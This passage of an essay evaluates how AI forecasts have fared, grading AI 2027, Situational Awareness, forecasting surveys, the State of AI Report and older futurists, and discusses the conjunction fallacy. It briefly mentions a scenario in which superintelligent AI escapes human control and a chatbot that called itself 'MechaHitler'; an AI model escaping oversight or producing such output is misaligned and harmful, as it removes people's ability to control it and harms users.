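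"Most qualitative claims on pace" is a weak result because some of the claims were easy to get right. The scenario described companies training their models to follow a written specification, which Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged was already true when they published. Other claims can't be graded yet. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can check whether a model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended, until something goes badly wrong.

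### From behind schedule to ahead of it

The verdict on *AI 2027* changed several times during 2026.

| Date | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February | 15 numerical predictions about 2025 | About 65% of the depicted pace |
| July | Preliminary analysis of newer data | About 75% |
| August | A revised set of predictions | 70–90% |
| November | AI-driven acceleration at one company | Five months ahead |

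The set of predictions behind these results changed in August, when the AI Futures Project removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions from its calculation. Removing the SWE-bench miss would tend to raise the average, while removing some compute predictions that had been on pace would tend to lower it. Dropping old predictions is reasonable if the aim is to measure current speed, but it means that the rise from 65% to 70–90% can't simply be read as AI progress speeding up.

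The November result came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had in the past. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

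*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into an acceleration of 1.7 times due to AI alone. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74.) This number compares progress today with progress in the past, so it is different from the pace multiplier, which compares progress with the scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI-driven acceleration reaches this level about five months later than it did at Anthropic.

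The writers had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, each had published a probability distribution from their current model, and even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 times by November 2026. His forecast receives a logarithmic score worse than −3.2, while a 50% forecast would have received −0.7. The writers took the result as evidence that the model was wrong and began looking for the reason.

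How far reality is ahead of the scenario depends on how one reads METR's data. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other companies. Converting 1.4 in the same way would give an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.3 times, a much less surprising figure. Outsiders can't easily choose between these figures because, although METR could publish its main conclusions freely, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) takes the report at close to face value and concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the company's own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra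 works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version.

The February and November verdicts can both be correct. Benchmark scores and valuations rose more slowly in 2025 than the scenario depicted. AI's contribution to research was among the slowest indicators in both February and August, but was ahead of the scenario in November. METR also thought that other factors had probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. Applying the February multiplier to the rest of the scenario would have put this level of acceleration well into 2028.

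The writers' own forecasts changed more than the verdict on their scenario did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a model in December that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, the update's forecasters all expected AI that could replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A government that had relaxed after the December forecast would have had less than a year before the same group's forecasts gave it reason to hurry. The original scenario, which had not changed, ended up closer to the group's November view than the more careful forecasts in between were.

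### Timing or structure

The pace multiplier only accounts for predicted events that happen earlier or later than a scenario said they would. If Chinese AI companies never merge, for example, it can't measure the error in predicting that they will.

The largest structural miss so far is in the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and makes acquiring compute a high priority. In August the AI Futures Project judged that this had not happened, while noting that its members are not experts on China. Yet two of the section's numbers on the balance between the two countries were roughly right. The scenario had Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and one analysis put the gap at about seven. It also gave China 12% of the world's compute, which the group still considered reasonable.

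The other important structural miss is the leading company's margin. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critical LessWrong post, objected that the real companies were much closer together, partly because researchers move between them and take ideas with them. By February 2026 the scenario's writers put the leader's margin at zero to two months. It isn't clear that any one company was leading, since different companies were ahead on different things.

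The size of the leading company's lead matters because it changes what companies and governments can do. A company that is nine months ahead can stop for three months to check whether its model is safe and still be in front, but a company that is one month ahead can't. With a lead that small, a government that wants a pause will have to persuade several companies at once. The error in the SWE-bench score was numerically larger but would hardly change what anyone should do. Counting each error as one miss, or averaging them, hides this difference in importance.

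Averaging also hides whether events happened in the order a scenario predicted. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which a reader of the scenario posted on LessWrong in April 2026, found that claims about security and governance were often running early while claims about capabilities were running late. The scenario predicts an AI that is very good at hacking in early 2027. The tracker judged that this happened about a year early, when Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself. An early claim and a late one can average out to look on pace, but a defender who expected hacking ability to follow the benchmarks would have been unprepared.

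*AI 2027* has been most accurate about how AI progress would happen. Its central claim is that companies would use coding agents to speed up AI research, and METR found this happening at Anthropic. Its magnitudes and dates have been moderately off in both directions, and its claims about particular actors have been the least accurate. The most important part of the story, in which superintelligent AI arrives and either escapes control or doesn't, can't be checked yet because its predicted dates haven't arrived.

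### Who does the grading

Most of these verdicts come from people grading their own work. Lifland and Kokotajlo made their grading more credible by publishing a spreadsheet of all the numerical predictions, choosing the less flattering average, and reporting the valuation and benchmark misses prominently.

Even so, the writers had a lot of discretion in grading their predictions. They judged the "spirit" of the coding agent prediction correct because people were using the agents increasingly autonomously, even though the detail about chat programs was doubtful. The scenario also said that there would no longer be incidents as extreme as some chatbot failures of 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". The writers listed this as a potential counterexample but noted that a footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompt, and that this incident was partly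 prompted. In August they found that their biggest error was in public salience, which they had measured with a survey, and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. A stricter grader would have marked more of these predictions wrong, though the writers may well be right about each one. They also seem unlikely to question their choice of measure when a claim comes true.

The 53-item tracker is the most systematic outside grading. Its maker works on AI adoption in Hamburg and has no connection with the scenario's writers. In April 2026 the counts were:

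- confirmed: 14
- ahead: 3
- on track: 10
- behind: 4
- emerging: 13
- not yet testable: 9

The first three groups add up to 27, or 51% of all the predictions. Leaving out the nine that nobody can test yet raises the share to 61%. Also leaving out those graded "emerging", a status for claims with some evidence but no firm verdict, raises it to 87% (27 of 31). Because all three percentages come from the same gradings, someone who wants to praise the scenario can cite 87%, while a critic can cite 51%.

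The *AI 2027 Tracker* isn't completely independent either. Its maker uses AI agents to collect evidence, approves each change of status himself, and calibrates where possible against outside sources, including the AI Futures Project's own grading. Its broad agreement with that grading is therefore weaker support than it looks. Its finding that security claims are running early is more useful, because the writers' February post had not made that point. They thought then that AI greatly helped human hackers but that its ability to hack alone was unclear.

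In June 2025, *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a series of Metaculus questions based on the scenario. Metaculus judges whether a claim came true using the question's wording, which removes much of the writers' discretion. But this method covers only the parts of the story that somebody can turn into a question.

### The criticisms of AI 2027

The most technical criticism concerned the model behind the scenario's dates. It extrapolated METR's time horizon until AI could do the work of an expert programmer. In one version, to which the forecasters gave roughly 40% of the weight, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. The first took 4.5 months, so the time needed for n doublings was

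4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years regardless of what AI can do at the start.

The starting point hardly matters in such a model, which is strange for an extrapolation. Going from tasks of 15 minutes to tasks of ten working years takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. If AI could initially manage only 15-second tasks, it would need about 22 doublings, which would take 41 months. Starting 60 times lower thus adds about four months, whereas it would add more than two years if the doubling time stayed constant at 4.5 months. Little evidence supported the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, yet the original model included no uncertainty about it.

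One defence is that the curve was only an approximation for a short period, and the model switched to another method once AI crossed a threshold. Still, the objection to the mathematics was sound. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, and in December 2025 the group replaced it. In August 2026 Lifland wrote that his own median of 2030 for superhuman coding looked more accurate than the old model's December 2028, but by November he and his colleagues expected something even more demanding in 2027. If they are right, the old model's date was too late, although its curve would be no more reasonable. The replacement was better considered, but it also failed its first big test, as the 4% figure shows.

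The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a broader criticism in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He called the scenario a work of fiction made to look like science, and complained that it gave no probabilities for its steps and no serious analysis of alternatives. He calculated that if the story depends on eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, its overall probability is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion.

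The conjunction rule does make the exact story very improbable, but Marcus's figure is so low mainly because he treats the steps as independent. Suppose that the first step has a 5% chance and that each later one has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is then 0.05 × 0.5⁷, or about 1 in 2,600, which is ten million times higher than his figure. Some dependence like this is more realistic than independence, because AI that greatly speeds up research would make several of the later steps more likely. Marcus's figure also covers only one ending, in which humans are gone and pet-like replacements have taken their place, and leaves out many other bad outcomes.

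Marcus's complaint about missing probabilities was partly right. The scenario gave probability distributions for when superhuman coding would arrive, in an appendix he called thoughtful, but no probabilities for the political events or the story as a whole. The AI Futures Project now publishes distributions for several technical milestones and has written a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The project still gives no probabilities for events like the consolidation of Chinese AI, which the first scenario got wrong.

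Marcus's own forecasts have been less accurate. He was close to right in doubting that AI agents would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo's February grading found that AI was helping a lot with coding and much less with the rest of research. But he overestimated how early the scenario was on this point. He thought it far more likely that such agents would remain at the stage of demonstrations and debugging for years, yet in 2026 METR attributed most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI.

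In a footnote, Marcus quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to the scenario's claim that AI would have "PhD-level knowledge of every field" by the end of 2025. Davis suspected that people who make such predictions often don't know what expert knowledge looks like outside computer science. The February grading discussed the passage mainly in terms of hacking and biological weapons. It noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their safety precautions for biology, but that is evidence about only one field. The writers had set no test for knowledge of every field, so the two sides could keep disagreeing however good AI became.

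### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's essay predicted AI at the level of human experts by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters, and a race between the United States and China. It makes dated predictions as part of an argument and has no month-by-month plot. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded eight of the essay's major predictions in mid-2026 and rated three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open, and two as too early to grade.

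The clear miss was the prediction that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would fade. The post's author thinks this undermines the essay's geopolitical argument more than people appreciate. Keeping a company's models secret does less to protect a national lead if anyone can download one that is nearly as good. Like the errors about China and the leader's margin in *AI 2027*, this one concerned what other actors would do, and it matters for policy.

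The essay also overestimated revenue, predicting that AI would be earning at a rate of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How Did Leopold Do*, a March 2026 evaluation by Jamie Harris, put the most generous figure at about $60 billion. The *Two-Year Scorecard* also cites spring reports of more than $25 billion for OpenAI and about $19–20 billion for Anthropic, and finds that revenue was behind the prediction on any of these counts. *AI 2027* slightly underestimated revenue for 2025, but it was started almost a year later and looked only a few months ahead, so the comparison is weak evidence of who forecasts revenue better.

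Two years after publication, half of the essay's eight major predictions were still unresolved. *AI 2027* made predictions for particular quarters, so 15 of its numbers could be graded after about nine months. Many were wrong, but they gave its writers and everyone else a reason to revise their expectations long before the main prediction could be graded.

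## How single forecasts and older predictions have fared

Forecasts made one question at a time only partly support the idea that coarse claims about AI come true and detailed ones fail. The record of long scenarios might suggest this idea, but single forecasts test it better because each is graded separately and an error in one does not carry over into the next. Forecasters mostly got the direction of AI progress right and the numbers wrong, and predictions that added a cause or a consequence came fully true less often than simpler ones. But AI researchers were also wrong by almost three decades about when a very broad milestone in mathematics would be reached.

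### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It received 421 responses, mostly from people it reached through X and the newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The respondents were far from typical of the public. Nearly three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

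| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
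| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

All seven numbers rose, as the median forecasts predicted, but the predicted sizes of the increases were much less reliable. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, while revenue was nearly twice its forecast and public concern was less than a third of its forecast. The median forecast and *AI 2027* were both too high on SWE-bench Verified, so that error doesn't seem to come from writing forecasts as a story.

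Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' annualized revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome. Most of the error came from revenue growing about 4.8 times, which hardly anyone expected.

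The Cybench error had a different cause. Many respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny, and they overestimated this reluctance. To forecast a published score, they had to predict what companies would publish as well as what AI could do.

The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. On the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, those forecasts score (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Nobody could grade a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025.

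Adding words to a claim doesn't always make it less likely. The conjunction rule doesn't apply when the added words follow an "or", because they give the claim a second way to come true. The weapons question is an example. OpenAI's "high" rating required a model either to help an expert develop a novel threat or to give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that novel threats would be hard for a model to develop, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they were wrong about the second condition, because models did become able to help people with basic training.

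### Todd's forecasts

Many people who forecast AI progress over a longer period were too cautious about the numbers. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd graded his own forecasts and compared them with other people's. In March 2025, he had argued that four drivers of AI progress would all keep working through 2028: training on more data and computing power, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and building software that turns models into agents. All four were still working as of October 2026.

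The numbers he gave to illustrate this trend did worse. He judged about three to be on track and three or four too low. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public who regularly answer questions about AI. In his formal forecasts there, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026, so AI came close to his 2030 figure more than three years early.

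The claim about the drivers has been right so far, but it was hard to get wrong. "Keep working" has no threshold, so progress could have been half or twice as fast without refuting it. The claim still had some content, since many people in early 2025 expected at least one of those methods to stop working. It would have helped someone decide whether to prepare for much stronger AI, but not how soon to be ready.

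Todd gives two reasons for the low numbers. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who expects the next step to be another two percentage points will be far too low. (The doubling has to stop somewhere, since no score can exceed 100%.)

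Both mistakes are about how fast a known trend would move, which is where a broad forecast helps least. Todd didn't always underestimate. His median forecast for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high. His vague prediction that most of the economy would carry on "pretty much as normal for a while" held up well.

### The 2054 forecast

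The clearest case of a coarse forecast going badly wrong is in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. One example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. The survey was the fourth in a series that began in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

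AI needed less than two years to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. It did so in September 2026. On 20 November the mathematician Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Two organisations that support the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, lists both among the prominent problems that mathematicians resolved that year with substantial help from AI.

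The survey question would have counted any method, any company and any of several problems, so answers to it should have been safer than a forecast that named Claude, the Riemann hypothesis and November. The median answer was still off by about 28 years, because the date was the hard part to predict. A median of 2054 means only even odds by then, so a researcher with a very wide range might have given some chance to 2026, but few can have thought it likely.

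A forecast about the same kind of event can score far better if it allows more time. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). A quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The 60% forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, which is quite good, while Todd's has a very poor 0.86. Yet one person could consistently hold both views. The 2040 forecast scored well because its window was long enough to include the unexpected proof in 2026, but it gave nobody any reason to expect a proof that year.

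Todd attributes his error to having expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. Leaving out detail doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, because a wrong belief about how AI works can affect the predicted date even when the forecast never mentions how AI works.

### The 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel

The largest test of experts on single questions about catastrophic risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, it collected forecasts from 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers are now known.

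| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters did so by more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Adjusting every forecast toward faster progress because of the AI results would have made the carbon capture forecasts even worse.

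Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

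The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on long-term danger to trust, but people who forecast the 38 questions well were not consistently more or less worried about existential risk than those who forecast them badly. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. A good record on detailed short-term questions is therefore weak evidence that someone's broad claims about the century are right.

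The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, where forecasts of benchmark scores have quickly gone out of date. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to Todd, the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025, more than twice what he had forecast for the end of 2026.

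In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts ranged from 3 hours among the public to 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, before the survey closed. The time horizon had roughly doubled, as the forecasters predicted, but more than seven months earlier than they expected.

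### The State of AI Report's record

The State of AI Report is a better source for comparing simple predictions with compound ones than these surveys, none of which was designed for that. Each edition of this annual review ends with up to ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. The report has graded 69 since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. It calls a prediction partial when it was right about the direction but failed on a specific condition. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partials.

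The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* lists the wording and verdict for each of the 30 graded predictions from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. A prediction counts here as compound if it adds a cause, purpose, consequence or second event to the main event, and as simple otherwise. To paraphrase two of them, "A Chinese lab will top a major leaderboard" is simple, and "Opposition to data centres will sweep the United States and sway elections" is compound. By this rule, 15 are simple and 15 are compound.

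| Type | Hits | Partials | Misses | Full hits | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (15) | 9 | 2 | 4 | 60% | 67% |
| Compound (15) | 3 | 7 | 5 | 20% | 43% |

The compound predictions came fully true a third as often as the simple ones. They weren't much more likely to fail outright. Nearly all the difference came from partly correct predictions, where the main event more or less happened but the added detail did not. For instance, AI risks did reach the UN Security Council, but the prediction required a cyberattack to trigger an emergency debate. Opposition to data centres did become a campaign issue, and candidates who shared it won primaries. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists this among the review's strongest calls, but the official grade is only partial because the review came out before the November elections, too early to tell whether the opposition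 had swayed any.

Seven of the compound predictions come from the 2025 edition, in which only two predictions came true. Excluding that edition, 8 of 12 simple predictions and 2 of 8 compound ones came true, so a single bad year doesn't explain the gap. The gap could be due to chance, since one at least as large as that in the table would appear about 6% of the time if the two types were equally likely to come true. Another reader would also probably classify a few of the predictions differently.

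Adding a number made much less difference than adding a cause or consequence. Of all 69 predictions, 20 include a sum of money, a quantity or a percentage. Nine of those were hits (45%), compared with 24 of the other 49 (49%). A number can be easy or hard to satisfy, depending on where the writer sets it. One successful prediction was that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, and the leading company, Waymo, drove about 1.5 million. An unsuccessful one was that the chip equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion, but it reached only about a third of that.

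Accuracy also seems to depend on the subject. In the editions up to 2024, predictions about products and company behaviour scored 75% with half credit, and those about geopolitics and investment scored 38%. Geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, so the exact figures mean little, but *AI 2027* was also weakest on what particular governments and companies would do.

The State of AI Report says its misses have more to do with timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. It graded this a miss, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. However, its prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off got the direction wrong, because investment more than doubled.

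### Kurzweil, Kahn and the science fiction writers

Most older predictions can now be checked because their dates have passed. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made well over 200 predictions about the world in 2009 and 2019. He later graded his predictions for 2009 and found 86% correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated fewer than half of the predictions for 2009, and about a quarter of those for 2019, as true or mostly true.

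In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Most entries were short phrases with no explanation of how the innovation would come about or who would produce it. Richard Albright reviewed the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) and judged that fewer than half had come true in time, although about 80% of those on computing and communications had. Many predictions failed even though they were vague, including "human hibernation," which still hasn't happened.

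In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research graded several hundred predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke were right on about half of their clear predictions, and Heinlein on far fewer. Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned the work, concluded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) that the results were respectable for people who often predicted casually, and that they gave no good reason to dismiss long-range forecasting. The programmer Dan Luu came to nearly the opposite view in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He found that most of the well-known futurists he checked were right 10% of the time or less, with Kurzweil at about 7%, and he thought more favourable reviews had given vague statements too much credit.

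Kurzweil's accuracy is 86%, somewhere under a half, or 7%, depending on the grader. Some of the spread comes from grading different predictions, but much of it comes from how lenient each grader was. A prediction that people will commonly use some device can be graded true if a few million enthusiasts own one, or false until most households do. Luu's strictness makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on a futurist's predictions, because they would have to act on the ordinary meaning of the words. Karnofsky also has a point, since a record of 50% on bold claims about the next 30 years would be impressive. Neither sorted the predictions by level of detail, so their disagreement doesn't show whether the less detailed ones did better.

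### Comparing hit rates across levels of detail

Lenient grading is the most obvious reason coarse claims may look better than they are. The State of AI Report predicted in 2018 that a lab in China would make "a significant research breakthrough". Its writers counted this as a hit because Chinese labs had won a video-recognition contest and trained an image model in four minutes. Almost any year would have produced a result that good. A vague word can also count against the forecaster. The 2025 edition predicted that AI agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery", and the writers gave themselves only partial credit because people didn't broadly agree that the reported discoveries were significant.

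Detailed claims sometimes get the same leniency. One of the three compound hits in the 30-prediction sample was that a large AI company would acquire or build a business making chips for running AI models. According to the scorecard, the writers broadened the wording to "acquires or builds" when they graded it in the 2024 edition. If the wording had required an acquisition, the prediction would probably have missed, leaving two hits out of 15.

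Forecasters also choose what to predict, and safe claims tend to be coarse. The writers acknowledge that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". Five of the 69 predictions said that something would stay as it was or fail to happen, for example that NVIDIA's challengers would not seriously weaken its position. Four of these were hits and one was partial. Two of the four hits were simple predictions, and without them the hit rate for simple predictions falls from 60% to 54%, which closes only a small part of the gap.

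Grouping predictions together can lower a forecaster's hit rate even when their knowledge stays the same. If someone makes five independent predictions, each with a 90% chance of coming true, and each is graded separately, the expected hit rate is 90%. If they combine the five into one story that counts as a hit only when every part comes true, the chance of a hit is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The story can fail because one event happened slightly later than predicted, even if the other four predictions were correct. That grade is fair if the reader needed all five to be true, but it is a poor measure of how much the forecaster knew.

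Subject matter can produce gaps just as large. In the AI Digest survey, respondents could give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. These ranges contained the true value 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 77% for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. Level of detail does not explain this spread of 29 percentage points, because the ranges were all for the same date and in the same format, and they came from much the same people. Comparing one person's coarse claims about economics with another's detailed claims about software would mix up the effects of forecaster, subject and level of detail.

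Hardly any studies have varied the level of detail while keeping the forecasters and the subject the same. LEAP came close when it asked one panel for probabilities on the Millennium Prize question by 2027, 2030 and 2040 (quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*), but only the date varied. A fuller study would ask the same people for the probability of a claim at several levels of detail, such as the four levels of the cybercrime claim, and later check whether the claims they gave 80% came true 80% of the time at every level. Nobody yet knows whether people allow properly for the conjunction rule or are more overconfident about detailed claims than about coarse ones.

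## How added detail misleads writers and readers

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people judge a claim more probable after someone adds a plausible detail, although the detail can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged. Students, doctors and professional forecasters all make this mistake. Detail can also draw attention away from what the writer left out. Writers of AI scenarios are probably at more risk of being misled than their readers, because they spend far longer with the story.

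### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

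The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion plus the suspension. Under the conjunction rule, the second figure should be no higher than the first, but it was more than three times as high. The error is even larger if a suspension could also happen without an invasion. If only half of the possible suspensions would follow an invasion, the second estimate should have been 0.07%, and 0.47% is almost seven times that.

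The congress participants made a similar but smaller error about oil. They gave a 30% drop in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, and the same drop with a dramatic rise in prices a 0.36% chance. Tversky and Kahneman suspected the gap was smaller because a large drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices. In a separate test, 245 students gave an average estimate of 2.2% for a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% for such a flood after an earthquake in California.

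Adding a cause seems to make a claim look most likely when the cause is plausible but readers would not have thought of it themselves. Another problem described a mild-mannered businessman with a smuggling conviction, now under police investigation, and asked students to rank what the police might conclude by how likely it was. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the option that he was a drug addict. The share was 50% when the option added that he had done it to stop the employee talking to the police. Much of a scenario writer's job is finding plausible causes that readers would not have thought of, so a well-written scenario is especially likely to have this effect.

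### When the detail is informative

Poland was under martial law at the time, and an invasion was a believable way for relations to collapse. The question about Poland may have alerted forecasters to this possibility, which the other group may not have thought of. Each forecaster could have reasoned sensibly from what they had in mind, and nobody contradicted themselves, because nobody gave both estimates.

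This is a fair defence of the individual forecasters, but the two averages still can't both be right. Someone who learns of a new route to an outcome should raise their estimate for the outcome by any route, and keep it at least as high as their estimate for the new route alone. A reader of an AI scenario can use this as a check. If the story made the danger more believable, the reader's probability for the coarse claim should have risen at least as much as their probability for the story.

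The defence also fails when the same person judges both statements, because that person can then use the detail for both answers. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 doctors problems about patients' symptoms. In one, a woman had a blood clot in her lung, which typically causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom. They hadn't read "partial paralysis" as ruling out other symptoms, since 60 of the 62 doctors who answered a question about this said they had assumed that others might be present.

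People make the same error with money at stake. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice appeared in 20 rolls. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without the first green. The shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does, but the longer one looks more like what a mostly green die would produce. The instructions never used the word "probability", so a misunderstanding of that word can't explain the choice.

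Another possible explanation is that the forecasters took "suspension" to mean suspension without an invasion. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that they couldn't have drawn this contrast, because each group saw only one statement. A statement that gives no cause might still make an event sound as if it would happen for no reason, which would lower people's estimates. That would also be a mistake, because such a statement covers every possible cause.

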